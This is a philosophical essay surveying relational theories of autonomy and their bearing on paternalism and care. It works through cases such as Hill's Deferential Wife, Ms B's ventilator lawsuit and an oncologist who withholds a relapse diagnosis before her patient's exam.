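The brother may not know what he is doing. In *Beyond Inadvertent Ventriloquism*, a paper on international development workers, Serene Khader describes an "unconscious unjustified paternalism" in people who can't easily tell what they want for someone from what is good for that person. The brother could sincerely believe that his sister prefers to stay in. Carers also have an interest in seeing acceptance. Carter (2025), in *Necessary care, moral practices and the cultivation of competent carers*, reports Kittay's view that responsible carers identify their own good and self-respect with the interests of the person who depends on them. Such carers are likely to be devoted, but they will also find it painful to notice that their help is unwelcome.

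A social worker who asked only whether the woman accepted her brother's care would find no problem. Using Engster's standard, she could also ask whether going dancing might be good for the woman. But the social worker visits only twice a year, and the rest of the time the brother applies the standard himself, with the same mistaken idea of what his sister enjoys. If people can't protest, an objective standard protects them only if someone other than the carer checks how it is applied, and that person needs to watch the woman dance before deciding that it is good for her.

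### Who judges what is good for the person?

Engster's standard handles the case of the widow better than completion does and, when there is an outside check, also the case of the woman who is never offered the dance class. It does so by letting someone else's judgement of a person's good count against her own, which is what Kantians object to. Without Engster's amendments, the parents who press broccoli on their grown daughter would be giving good care whenever they were right about her welfare.

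Whether the charge returns therefore depends on what Engster means by respect. In the work that Randall discusses, he meant little more than not degrading people. If he still means that, the parents can listen politely to their daughter, insist anyway, and meet the standard, so her complaint stands. If he means respect in Darwall's sense, her refusal settles what she eats, and care that ignores it isn't good care. But then her protection comes from her authority to refuse, which Engster would have added to care from outside.

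Completion doesn't capture that authority either, because accepting a benefit is different from authorising someone to provide it. Suppose the dying campaigner's sister cancels her meetings behind her back. The campaigner may come to enjoy the rest, which makes the care look complete, and still say that her sister had no business interfering. Kittay could reply that the campaigner hasn't taken it up as care while she resents the interference. But then whether the sister did wrong depends on the campaigner's temper, since a more placid woman who didn't mind the same interference would have received care.

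Sarah Clark Miller took another approach in *A Kantian Ethic of Care?* (2005). She argued for a duty to care that aims to strengthen and safeguard the agency of people in need, which she described as non-paternalistic. A sister who accepted this duty would probably offer to drive the campaigner to her meetings and to write letters for her when she was tired. She might also cancel tonight's meeting without asking, so that the campaigner would live long enough to run more of them.

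## What makes a choice a person's own, on relational accounts of autonomy?

A duty to safeguard someone's agency, such as the one Miller proposed, is only as clear as the idea of agency behind it. To protect the campaigner's decisions, her sister has to know which of them are the campaigner's own. Other people influenced all of them, so the sister can't look for decisions made without influence. Somebody taught the campaigner to care about rivers, and she took up this one because her children go to school beside it.

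Many earlier feminists distrusted autonomy because they associated it with the "self-made man" who needs nobody and lets no attachment sway him. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader recalls the feminist complaint that such a man can live the life of the mind only because someone else cooks his meals. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) rejected the ideal of the self-sufficient chooser but kept the ideal of self-government. Veltman and Piper call the collection a landmark in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014).

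Mackenzie argues in a chapter of their volume that feminists should keep the ideal of autonomy. Women need some control over their lives to free themselves, and oppression is wrong partly because it damages this control. She also holds that the rights, welfare and autonomy of individuals limit what groups may claim from them. So "relational" describes how people become who they are and what they need to govern themselves. It doesn't give a family a share in its members' decisions. Nancy Hirschmann, in the same volume, is more suspicious of the relational ideal. She thinks it reflects how sexist societies bring up girls, who learn to attend to others at the cost of an independent self.

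### Two distinctions

Relational theorists disagree about whether the content of a choice affects its autonomy. On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person reflects on it in the right way, whatever she chooses. A strong substantive account rules out some contents, such as a preference to be subservient. A weak substantive account places no direct limit on what people can autonomously choose, but requires them to have certain attitudes to themselves, such as self-respect.

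Relational accounts also differ on what relationships contribute to autonomy. On a causal account, other people help or hinder its development, as a teacher helps or hinders a pianist, so a person can remain autonomous after those relationships end. On a constitutive account, relationships are part of what autonomy is, as having a spouse is part of being married, so a person cannot be autonomous without them.

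The two distinctions cut across each other, as Stoljar shows in her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Procedural accounts are usually causal. On such accounts, a harsh upbringing may ruin someone's ability to reflect, but if the ability survives, she is autonomous however badly people treat her. Andrea Westlund's account allows choices with any content but is constitutive, because it defines autonomy through a person's readiness to answer to others. Weak substantive accounts can be causal or constitutive. Trudy Govier's, for example, requires self-trust but treats relationships only as causes that strengthen or weaken it.

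Stoljar counts strong substantive accounts as constitutively relational because they make autonomy depend on a fact outside the person's mind, namely whether the choice is morally permissible or correct. The label fits rather loosely, since that fact need not involve a relationship with anybody.

### The wife and the student

Philosophers test these accounts on a few well-known cases, such as Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She dresses to her husband's taste, entertains the guests he chooses and gladly moves to another city for his career, leaving her friends behind. He doesn't defer to her on other matters in return. She seldom forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

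Paul Benson described an eighteen-year-old student who gets excellent marks, has many friends and leads a busy, challenging life. She often feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", so she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure.

Both women have come to accept standards that count against them, which philosophers call internalised oppression. The wife defers to one man, while the student conforms to a standard that nobody in particular imposes on her. Neither is ill or under threat, so Uma Narayan would count both as autonomous. She requires only that a person be a normal adult, without serious impairments and free from outright coercion. Most feminist theorists think these conditions are too weak, because oppression seldom works by making people ill or threatening them.

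### Reflecting on one's desires

Harry Frankfurt's account is the usual starting point for procedural theories. People have attitudes towards their own desires, and Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly identifies with it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he were rid of the craving isn't governing himself when he lights up. The father with failing lungs is governing himself, because he treasures his evening smoke. Westlund points out that the Deferential Wife passes this test, since she is so unambivalent about her role. The student seems to pass too, because she feels bad about her looks but not about wanting to improve them.

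Critics object that a hypnotist could plant a desire in someone together with wholehearted approval of it, and Frankfurt would have to count the desire as her own. Mackenzie adds that people are normally ambivalent about some of what they care about, so demanding wholeheartedness is unrealistic. If the wife began to resent the move to the new city, Frankfurt would also have to say that she was governing herself less well than before, although her resentment might be the first opinion she had formed for herself in years.

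John Christman thinks that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it arose. In his essays of the early 1990s, a desire is her own if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he instead holds that a desire is not authentically hers if reflecting critically on the history that led to it would alienate her from it, meaning that she would judge it badly or feel badly about it. She has to be capable of such reflection, but she need not carry it out.

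Benson argued against Christman's earlier test that the student had absorbed the norms of beauty so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. She is more likely to fail the later test, because she might feel cheated if she read about how advertisers taught girls to worry about their skin. But she might just as well shrug and say that everyone learns their tastes somewhere. The wife could respond in the same way to the history of her own upbringing. Susan Babbitt argues that even with full information, good reasoning and a vivid imagination, the wife would still choose deference, because being inferior to men is part of who she takes herself to be. Babbitt was objecting to a test of ideal reasoning drawn from John Rawls, but her argument also counts against Christman's test.

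Marilyn Friedman asks whether a person has reflected on her wants and endorsed them. This reflection can be quick and can consist partly of feelings. Friedman accepts that a woman may autonomously stay with an abusive husband if she does so because of religious norms she really cares about. Friedman warns that choices made under coercion are a less reliable guide to what someone cares about, but thinks they can still express it. She also thinks a person may rank her own future autonomy below other things.

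On Friedman's account, a choice that reflects a woman's deepest commitments passes the threshold for autonomy, but a woman who rejects "autonomy-devaluing norms" is more autonomous than one who lives by them. The Deferential Wife is therefore autonomous to a low degree, provided she has reflected. The student probably ranks higher, since a norm about hair doesn't require her to stop making her own decisions. Friedman's threshold doesn't depend on what people choose, but her ranking above it does, so she has moved some way from a purely procedural view.

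Diana Meyers, whose account is also mainly procedural, puts more weight on the learned skills of discovering, defining and directing oneself.

### Self-worth and the people who sustain it

The main objection to all these accounts is that someone can reflect well and still live by norms that degrade her. In 1994 Benson responded by adding a condition about how people see themselves. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman, prone to emotional outbursts in public, whose husband is a doctor and treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him and the science behind him, so she seems to have good reasons to believe she is ill, and she becomes helpless and disoriented. She can still reason, but Benson denies that she acts freely, because she no longer feels worthy to act. In his view, to act freely a person must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct by standards she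 thinks others might fairly apply to her.

This extends the complaint against well-meaning helpers. The Kantian charge is against someone who takes over another person's decisions, but the doctor can leave every decision to his wife once she has stopped trusting herself. Kind people can do similar damage. Carolyn McLeod, who makes self-trust a condition of autonomy, discusses Anna, who is in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks. People in Anna's position hear that it was "a blessing in disguise", and they begin to doubt that they have anything to grieve about. Nobody has overruled Anna, but she has become less able to rely on her own feelings in deciding what to do.

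By Benson's condition, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy if she doesn't think she is competent to answer for her own conduct. Hill's description suggests that she doesn't, though a wife who was proud of her devotion might. The student is a harder case for Benson. Stoljar argues that she may well regard herself as competent, because she accepts the norms of the fashion industry and can explain how she is meeting them. She may even be buying beauty treatments to improve her sense of her own worth. If she does regard herself as competent, she is autonomous by the condition Benson later adopted, although he had used her as an example against Christman.

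Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth think that to be autonomous, people need self-respect, meaning that they regard themselves as legitimate sources of reasons and as the equals of others. They also need trust in their own feelings and judgements, and enough self-esteem to find their projects worth pursuing. People normally gain and keep these attitudes through recognition from others, so they can lose them through contempt or neglect.

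Their list helps distinguish the two women. The wife may have plenty of self-esteem, if her husband praises her devotion to everyone they meet, but she has little self-respect, because she doesn't give her wishes the same standing as his. The student might defend her views confidently in a seminar and still doubt her worth whenever she sees herself in a mirror. Both would then be less autonomous than they could be, though neither would lack autonomy altogether.

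More self-regard isn't always better, however. Mackenzie specifies that the attitudes must be "appropriate", but leaves open how to tell appropriate self-esteem from conceit. McLeod thinks self-trust must be justified, so people who overrate their own competence lack the kind that autonomy requires. On her view, autonomy depends both on facts about a person's abilities and on how the person feels about them.

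### Answering for oneself

Westlund keeps the idea that autonomous people answer for themselves, but doesn't require them to think themselves worthy of doing so. On her account, an autonomous person is disposed to "hold herself answerable, for her action-guiding commitments, to external critical perspectives". Roughly, when somebody asks why she lives as she does, she treats the question as one she has to answer. She doesn't have to convince the critic or change her own mind.

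If someone asked the Deferential Wife why the couple moved, she would give her husband's reasons. If they criticised those reasons, she would have to ask him for a reply. Westlund thinks people like her will almost certainly fail the test. But Westlund doesn't think subordination alone makes a woman fail. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is ready to listen and respond to people who challenge it, even though their arguments don't persuade her, and the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous.

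The student would probably pass, since people who have embraced a norm can often defend it with confidence. Stoljar regards this as a weakness in Westlund's account. Benson doubts that the account is formal, as Westlund claims. She calls it formal because it doesn't require anyone to accept a particular way of justifying themselves, but he replies that holding oneself answerable already means applying some expectation to oneself.

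The test could also be hard on people who are shy or don't find words easily. Mackenzie considers a similar worry about her own account, and answers that people can meet such conditions to different degrees. In a later chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, Westlund explains why anyone would take criticism seriously. She argues that autonomous people care for themselves, and so take care over their reasons and take responsibility for their judgements. If she is right, self-government depends on a kind of care, namely care for oneself.

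### Stoljar's feminist intuition

The student therefore passes most of the tests. In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition", her essay in the 2000 collection, Stoljar thinks that any account on which the student passes has missed what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* (Lee 2022) sets out Stoljar's argument, which relies on a study by Kristin Luker.

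In *Taking Chances*, Luker asked why women who could get contraception and knew how to use it still had unwanted pregnancies, followed by abortions. She wanted to rebut the view that they were irrational. From her interviews she concluded that they had weighed the drawbacks and benefits of contraception and decided to take the risk. Some of these drawbacks and benefits came from norms about women that the interviewees mentioned, such as that it is unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that bearing children makes her more worthy, and that she may have to prove her fertility before a man will marry her.

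Stoljar accepts that these women were reasoning, and argues that they would meet every condition procedural theorists have proposed, because they endorsed their choices, had coherent attitudes and knew what they wanted. In her view, they lacked normative competence, which requires true beliefs and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions. A woman who believes that motherhood increases her worth believes something false, and because she has internalised the norm, she can't see that it is false. The student's belief that her looks determine her worth is false in the same way, so on Stoljar's account her choices aren't autonomous either. The same would be true of the wife if she believes that women should serve.

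Elizabeth Sperry, whose objections Lee reports, doubts Stoljar's reading of the interviews. A woman may act on a norm because she believes it or because other people do. In the 1960s women had strong economic and social reasons to marry, and a woman who knew that men wanted proof of fertility had to deal with those men whatever her own views. One interviewee stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry describes as a protest against the norms. Her objection doesn't refute Stoljar's account of women who have really internalised their oppression, but it means nobody can recognise them from their choices alone.

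Lee objects that Stoljar's account applies just as well to oppressors. Meyers describes an unregenerate macho male who thinks he should overpower his wife, sometimes beats her, and respects himself for it. He too has absorbed a false norm and can't see that it is false, so on Stoljar's account he is no more autonomous than the women in Luker's study. Lee finds this implausible because the man's position in society gives him advantages the women lack, and argues that someone's autonomy depends on what her circumstances allow her to do as well as on what she can see.

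### Who is actually in control

In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana holds that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances. People are autonomous if they have actual power and authority over the important matters in their lives. Her account concerns whole lives, while most of the others concern particular choices. On her account, feudal serfs weren't autonomous, even if they approved of the arrangement, because their lord controlled the routine of their lives. A woman under the Taliban who can't earn a living, has no legal custody of her children and may travel only with a male relative's permission isn't autonomous either, even if she devoutly accepts these rules.

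Oshana says that the Deferential Wife isn't autonomous either, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Desires are irrelevant on this view, so a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in his cell is autonomous, as long as he can reason competently and his new circumstances leave him in control. Whether the wife is autonomous therefore depends on her husband. She isn't if he decides where they live and holds the money, but if he keeps asking what she would like and she keeps telling him to choose, it is less clear that anyone has power over her. The student runs her own life, so she is presumably autonomous on Oshana's account.

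Christman objects that people under severe oppression can still have commitments that are truly theirs, and that Oshana in effect builds an ideal of equality into the definition of autonomy. Stoljar discusses Jehovah's Witnesses imprisoned in Nazi concentration camps, many of whom continued to live by their religious convictions. Cossette-Lefebvre (2024), in *Equal Societies, Autonomous Lives*, argues that these prisoners were autonomous in one sense, since they lived authentic moral lives, but that it would be wrong to call them fully autonomous without an adequate range of options. He thinks accounts like Oshana's are meant to identify the conditions people need, not to grade their individual decisions.

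The woman whose brother offers her television or a jigsaw, and never mentions the dance class, chooses the jigsaw. On most tests of reflection, that choice is her own, and there may be nothing wrong with her attitude to it. But Susan Brison argues that people are less autonomous when they have too few significant options, and the woman has only two, neither very significant.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

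Mackenzie thinks that theorists have been talking at cross purposes because they assume that autonomy is a single thing with a single set of conditions. In her 2014 chapter she divides it into three dimensions, which affect one another:

- *Self-determination* is having the freedom and the opportunities to make important choices about one's life. It covers what Oshana cares about, such as political liberty and a real range of options.
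- *Self-governance* is having the skills to make choices that fit one's sense of who one is. It takes in competence and authenticity, and Mackenzie favours Christman's test of authenticity.
- *Self-authorisation* is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It requires a readiness to answer for oneself, suitable attitudes such as self-respect, and recognition from others.

Each is a matter of degree. People can also have more autonomy in one part of life than another, like a woman who runs a department at work but obeys her husband at home.

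The Jehovah's Witnesses had very little self-determination, but some of them had a good deal of self-governance and self-authorisation. The Deferential Wife is weakest in self-authorisation. She may also lack self-determination, depending on how much her husband controls. Her self-governance could be largely intact if, on reflection, she would accept how she came to have her preferences. The student has excellent opportunities and reasons well, but she is weaker in the authenticity of her concern with her looks and in how she values herself.

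| Account | What it requires | Deferential Wife | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Wholehearted identification with the desire | Autonomous | Autonomous* |
| Christman | No alienation on reflecting on the desire's history | Autonomous, unless its history would repel her* | Probably autonomous |
| Friedman | Reflective endorsement, above a threshold | Autonomous to a low degree* | Autonomous, perhaps to a higher degree* |
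| Benson (1994) | A sense of being worthy to answer for one's conduct | Not autonomous, if she lacks that sense | Probably autonomous |
| Anderson and Honneth | Self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, sustained by recognition | Less autonomous, for want of self-respect* | Less autonomous, for want of self-esteem* |
| Westlund | Readiness to answer to critics | Almost certainly not autonomous | Probably autonomous |
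| Stoljar (2000) | Ability to recognise oppressive norms as false | Not autonomous* | Not autonomous |
| Oshana | Actual control over important matters | Not autonomous | Autonomous* |
| Mackenzie | Three dimensions, each a matter of degree | Weak in self-authorisation, perhaps in self-determination* | Strong in self-determination, mixed in the others* |

An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the account's conditions. Several of the other verdicts depend on details that Hill and Benson didn't supply.

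In *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie (2021) suggests that the three dimensions could resolve the debates between these theorists. The dimensions explain why each verdict in the table can seem right to someone. Mackenzie also thinks the bar should be higher or lower in different settings. In a democracy, for example, citizens should have extensive opportunities, but the bar for counting as self-governing should be low. Stoljar asks whether any of the dimensions is necessary for autonomy, and whether someone who has only one can be fully autonomous. Mackenzie rejects the search for a single set of conditions, so she doesn't have to answer these questions in general. But a friend who wants to know whether the wife's decision to move was really her own has to choose which dimension matters in this case.

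### Governing oneself and choosing rightly

Of the accounts in the table, only Stoljar's plainly implies that the student lacks autonomy, and that verdict depends on an evaluation of the norm the student follows. Benson makes the standard objection that strong substantive accounts confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. People can make foolish, immoral or self-abasing choices that are entirely their own. Hill, for instance, traces the wife's lack of autonomy to a moral failure to treat herself as an equal, but a critic can agree that she is making a moral mistake and still think that the mistake is her own.

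Stoljar has a partial defence. Normative competence is an ability, as Benson says of such views in general, and people don't always use their abilities. A woman who could see that a norm was false but followed it anyway, for an easier life, would be choosing badly but still autonomously. However, Stoljar also requires true beliefs, and it is hard to require true beliefs about matters such as what gives a woman worth without requiring the right values. A woman who sincerely thinks that motherhood is the highest calling may have considered the alternatives more carefully than her critics.

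Susan Wolf's example of JoJo raises the same difficulty. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to share his father's values completely. Wolf argues that he is neither free nor responsible, because his childhood left him unable to tell right from wrong. She may be right that he isn't responsible, but his cruelty could still be his own. Benson gave up his early account, which also relied on normative competence, partly to keep autonomy and responsibility separate.

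The procedural theorist faces the opposite problem. If content never matters, then the more thoroughly a society persuades women that they are inferior, the fewer of them will feel alienated from the idea, and the more of their deference will count as autonomous. Friedman's ranking and Meyers's requirement of self-respect are meant to reduce this problem while keeping the procedural approach.

The weak substantive accounts seem the most promising compromise, because they can explain what has gone wrong for the doctor's wife in Benson's example without judging what she wants. But they depend on facts about how a woman sees herself, which other people may easily misread, and Khader objects that relational accounts make oppressed people look less entitled to decide for themselves. A strong substantive account would give a helper more grounds for intervening. If the campaigner's sister believed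 that a woman's devotion to a cause was only a taught habit of self-sacrifice, she could say that the campaigner had never really chosen the river, without claiming to know better than the campaigner what was good for her.

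## When do relational accounts permit stepping into someone's decision?

Even if the campaigner took on the river only because she grew up believing that good women wear themselves out for others, as her sister thinks, that alone doesn't permit her sister to cancel the meetings. Her sister also needs the premise that people may overrule someone for her own good when the decision isn't really hers. Relational theorists disagree about that premise and about why a decision might fail to be someone's own, so their accounts permit different kinds of help.

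### What each account permits

On a procedural account, a decision fails to be autonomous when the person's reflection is distorted, so a helper may try to restore it. Christman counts overwhelming emotion, depression, drugs, intimidation and manipulation among the things that distort reflection. If the campaign's organiser has been telling the campaigner that children will fall ill whenever she misses a meeting, her sister may show her that this is untrue, and might even keep him away for a few days. But if the campaigner thinks it over in peace and still wants to go, her sister has no further grounds on this account for stepping in.

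On a weak substantive account, the person may lack self-respect or self-trust. Nobody can force these on her, and they depend on how others treat her, so a helper has to consider how she herself treats the person. McLeod thinks that health professionals have a duty to strengthen their patients' self-trust, as part of respecting autonomy. For Anna, this would mean staff who took her grief over the miscarriage seriously. Such accounts give a helper a strong reason not to overrule anyone, because overruling a woman is unlikely to teach her to trust her own judgement. But they set no obvious limit on encouragement. The campaigner's self-esteem could always be higher, and she may not want her sister to keep trying to raise it.

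A strong substantive account gives the sister much more support for stepping in. If the campaigner is following a false norm about women, Stoljar's 2000 account implies that her decision isn't autonomous, however long the sisters talk about it. Cancelling the meetings would then go against the campaigner's wishes but not her autonomy. Oshana's account can lead to a similar result, since someone else could in principle increase a person's control over her life against her will. Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve the autonomy of a competent person who is endangering it.

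### Does a lack of autonomy remove the protection?

Holroyd (2008), in *On the relational conditions for autonomy*, lists several roles that philosophers give the concept of autonomy, including grounding respect and setting the limits of legitimate paternalism. In *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions* (2009), Holroyd argues that no account can fill the second role if it makes certain social relations necessary for autonomy, because it can't identify the people we ought to protect from hard paternalism, whichever relations it requires.

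Oshana describes two women who come to embrace life as submissive housewives through the same reasoning, but only one lives in a society that would let her leave. Oshana can count the woman who cannot leave as less autonomous. If protection from interference depends on autonomy, officials may overrule her more readily, although she reasons just as well and has fewer ways to resist them.

Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that accounts that make good social conditions part of autonomy, as in Oshana's work and Stoljar's later essays, make it appropriate to treat oppressed people paternalistically. She had earlier objected to strong substantive accounts. She exempts Westlund's account, which Westlund argues in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) is neutral about which lives are good.

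Khader criticizes accounts on which oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than their oppressors. If autonomy gives people the authority to run their own lives, then on these accounts oppressed people would have a weaker claim to that authority. Procedural theorists may also find that oppression has stunted someone's ability to reflect, but they have to establish this about that person.

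These accounts can also make coercion appear to increase autonomy. A woman acting alone can't easily escape the expectation of large breasts by refusing implants, because other women will keep getting them. Clare Chambers has therefore supported a ban on breast implants. If freedom from that expectation is part of autonomy, a ban might make women more autonomous, including those who want the operation.

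The loss to those women then becomes hard to see. Khader describes Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, watches her figure and hides her irritation because colleagues would otherwise think her less competent or hostile. Suppose she has come to enjoy some of this. A reform that ended it would give her new opportunities but take away something she cares about. On a constitutive account, opportunities and self-government are both parts of autonomy, so a theorist could add them up and conclude that Lydia had gained autonomy, whatever she said. In Uma Narayan's higher-stakes example, some women wear the veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity. They are the people most likely to know that closing the shrine in the name of their freedom would leave them poorer.

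Oshana replies to this kind of objection that oppressive conditions diminish people's autonomy, and that a concept reflecting this merely describes the damage. Khader answers that when several reasonable conceptions compete, we have some choice between them and should consider what people will do with each. Khader's answer seems fair for a technical term used mainly to justify how we treat people. It would be less persuasive to someone who thinks that autonomy simply is control over one's life, and that a conception should be judged only by whether it is true.

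A better reply is that a judgement about someone's autonomy need not settle whether others may interfere with her. Stoljar holds that the justification for coercion depends on harm. At some points, Oshana appeals to negative freedom (freedom from interference by others) and Mackenzie appeals to rationality. Khader objects that these principles still depend on autonomy, because liberals usually value freedom from interference for allowing people to live autonomously. If theorists split autonomy into a minimal kind that protects people and a richer kind that doesn't, she asks what the richer kind adds, since we already have the word "opportunity".

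This last complaint is weaker than her main one. Polling clerks don't ask whether a voter has thought for herself, and one good reason for keeping the bar for voting low is that we would distrust anybody who offered to assess voters. Protection from paternalism could work the same way. A theorist could then say that the campaigner's devotion to the river isn't fully her own and still hold that her sister may not cancel anything. But in that case the richer account of autonomy would help the sister decide only what she might encourage, not whether she may step in.

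### Normative authority and two patients

*Autonomía relacional, autoridad normativa y perfeccionismo* (2019), a Spanish translation of Mackenzie's 2008 article, develops this reply through the cases of two patients. It concerns "normative authority", a person's authority to make the important decisions in her own life, for her own reasons.

Ms B, a 43-year-old social worker, became paralysed from the neck down after a malformed blood vessel damaged her spinal cord. She needed a ventilator to breathe and asked the hospital to switch it off, as she had requested in a living will. Three psychiatrists found her competent, but two of them changed their reports. The hospital kept the ventilator on, and her doctors prescribed antidepressants. She sued for trespass. In 2002 the High Court in London ruled in her favour. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, held that Ms B's right to decide outweighed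 the doctors' view of what was best for her.

The judge drew on the philosopher Kim Atkins, who argues that we should respect autonomy out of humility, because nobody can experience another person's life from the inside. Mackenzie thinks humility is not enough, because a person's own point of view may be divided or shaped by other people's contempt.

Her second example is Mrs H, a patient in a doctor's account of a real case. Surgeons have amputated Mrs H's leg below the knee because of an aggressive bone cancer. Her husband, who is ashamed of her and regards her disability as too great a burden, has left her. She has always thought of herself as a wife, and now feels worthless. She tells the staff that she wants to die and will refuse further treatment if the cancer spreads, although her doctors think her chances in the short and medium term are quite good.

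Mackenzie argues that people can claim normative authority only if they see themselves as a legitimate source of it, which takes the self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem that Anderson and Honneth describe. Ms B had all three and needed the court only to make the hospital recognise her authority. Mrs H has little of any of them. Mackenzie concludes that the staff would not respect her autonomy by simply agreeing to her request now, for the reasons she gives. They should try to understand her perspective and then try to change it, perhaps by helping her to see herself as a friend, a grandmother or the gifted seamstress she is. Mackenzie denies that this must be paternalistic or coercive.

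Christman worries that theorists who call people non-autonomous expose them to interference. Mackenzie replies that citizens should need only a minimal level of autonomy to be protected from state paternalism. She separates the question of how well developed someone's autonomy is from the question of how others should treat that person. She adds that Mrs H would probably fail Christman's tests of competence, so he needs to answer the worry about interference too.

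Trying to persuade Mrs H is easy to defend, partly because she doesn't yet need the treatment she is refusing, so staff have time to talk to her without overriding her decision. The case is harder if the cancer spreads and she still refuses after months of kindness. If the minimal threshold protects her refusal, staff must accept it, even if her reasons are the same ones that Mackenzie found inadequate.

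Mackenzie seems to want this result, since she says her view doesn't support coercive paternalism. But she also endorses a view like Joseph Raz's, that institutions should promote autonomy as part of a good life. As she describes it, Raz's position allows coercive policies to prevent people from damaging their own autonomy, though not to discourage choices that are merely worthless. A patient who refuses life-saving treatment ends her autonomy. Without the threshold, that exception could apply to Mrs H, and even Ms B.

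### A helper who causes the incapacity

Ms B could fight the psychiatrists' verdict partly because she trusted her own judgement. A less confident woman might have started to believe them. Christman (2014), in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism*, argues that the standard approach to paternalism overlooks this possibility. On that approach, a helper checks whether someone is rational, informed and autonomous to decide whether to leave her alone or consider stepping in, without asking whether the helper's own attitude affects the answer.

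Christman's example is Irina, a traumatised young woman who has just escaped forced prostitution in a foreign country. An aid worker is helping her decide whether to go home or stay, in which case she might return to prostitution. The worker could also override Irina's wishes by putting her on a special programme or handing her over to the immigration authorities. Christman notes that many women in this position are resourceful. But Irina depends partly on the worker to rebuild her sense of who she is. If the worker treats her as too damaged to think for herself, Irina may lose some of the ability she has recovered. The standard approach would then permit paternalism because Irina isn't autonomous, even though the worker's disrespect helped to undermine her autonomy. Christman calls this implication unpalatable.

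The standard approach also allows the worker to do her duty by walking away. Christman distinguishes respecting autonomy, which limits what people may do to one another, from valuing it, which gives them a reason to protect it or bring it about. Kantian opponents of paternalism rely on respect, so a worker could have followed their principle by leaving Irina entirely alone, even though Irina might then have been unable to make any decision of her own.

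A rule that nobody may rely on an incapacity she helped to cause could block the first of these results. It would stop the aid worker, but not a more respectful colleague who later took over the case and found Irina as the first worker had left her. The colleague would have to decide how much weight to give to what Irina says now. She would also have to be careful how she questioned Irina, because a suspicious interview could make Irina less sure of herself.

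### Maternalism

If people's autonomy depends on those around them, it may matter who steps in. Laura Specker Sullivan and Fay Niker (2018) use the word "maternalism" for acting for someone's benefit, without their expressed consent, in a way that takes their autonomy into account. They don't mean a gentler or more feminine kind of paternalism. A maternalist acts on a wish the other person hasn't expressed because she thinks she knows him well enough to tell what he would want, whereas a paternalist typically thinks she knows better than he does what is good for him.

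Specker Sullivan and Niker think two conditions must hold before maternalism can be justified. The two people must have a continuing relationship of mutual trust, and the person who intervenes must know the other well enough to judge that she will support his autonomy and not undermine it. To explain what knowing someone well involves, they borrow four criteria from Bonnie Talbert:

1. She has dealt with him face to face many times, and some of those occasions were recent.
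2. The circumstances allowed him to reveal important aspects of himself, and he did so.
3. He hasn't deceived her about himself in any important respect.
4. She has seen accurately what he revealed, without bias or some other impairment getting in the way.

These conditions do rule some people out. When Sabina secretly paid Ernest's debts, she might have said she was acting on a wish he hadn't thought to express. But Ernest would be furious if he found out, so either she doesn't know him well or she is ignoring what she knows.

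The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to oneself, since biased people seldom notice their bias. Specker Sullivan and Niker concede that only the outcome shows whether someone knew the other person well enough. Kittay's "not yet care" has the same drawback, because the helper has to act before she can find out. The outcome may also mislead her, since a helper who hardly knows someone can guess correctly.

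Maternalism avoids part of the Kantian charge, because the maternalist doesn't replace a person's idea of what is good for him with her own. But she still replaces his decision with her prediction of it. A woman who fills in her husband's ballot exactly as he would have done has still taken his vote. Shiffrin objected to taking over what belongs to another person, and an accurate prediction doesn't answer that objection. Specker Sullivan and Niker accept that maternalism is wrong on the ordinary view of paternalism, and expect many actual instances to be unjustified on their own view too.

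### Susan and Brad

For example, Susan, an oncologist, has known Brad since he first had cancer five years ago, and has seen him through chemotherapy and check-ups. The last few check-ups were normal, but new results indicate that the cancer has returned. Brad is an anxious man, and bad news sometimes panics him so much that he can't think clearly. In three days he is taking an exam to qualify as an alternative practitioner. He has studied for it for a long time and is looking forward to his new job. He tries to seem confident, but Susan can see that he is nervous. She says nothing about the results and invites him for a talk in a week.

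On the usual definitions this is paternalism, regardless of the five years. A doctor who met Brad half an hour ago and withholds such news from every patient who comes alone would also be acting paternalistically. Yet the two cases seem different, because the new doctor is applying a general policy to a man she knows nothing about, while Susan is relying on what she has learned about Brad.

Susan has a reasonable case for waiting a week to tell him, assuming the delay won't affect his treatment. If he hears now, he may fail an exam that matters a great deal to him, and he will be in no state to think about treatment either. If he hears after the exam, he can concentrate on treatment, perhaps with more confidence if he has done well. On a weak substantive account, the delay could count as supporting his autonomy.

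On the other hand, Brad might have wanted those days for something else. He might have postponed the exam, spent the time with his family, or sat the exam anyway to prove that the illness wouldn't stop him. Susan has assumed that he couldn't cope with the choice, the attitude that worried Christman in the case of Irina.

It isn't clear that Susan meets Talbert's criteria either. She has dealt with Brad often, but mostly while he was ill or waiting to hear whether he was, when most people would seem anxious. He is also about to earn his living from alternative medicine, and may have views about cancer treatment that he has never mentioned to his oncologist. If she reasons that she wouldn't want bad news just before an exam, she is doing what Noddings calls projecting herself into someone else.

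Her timing is also hard to defend, since the exam explains three days of silence and she has chosen seven.

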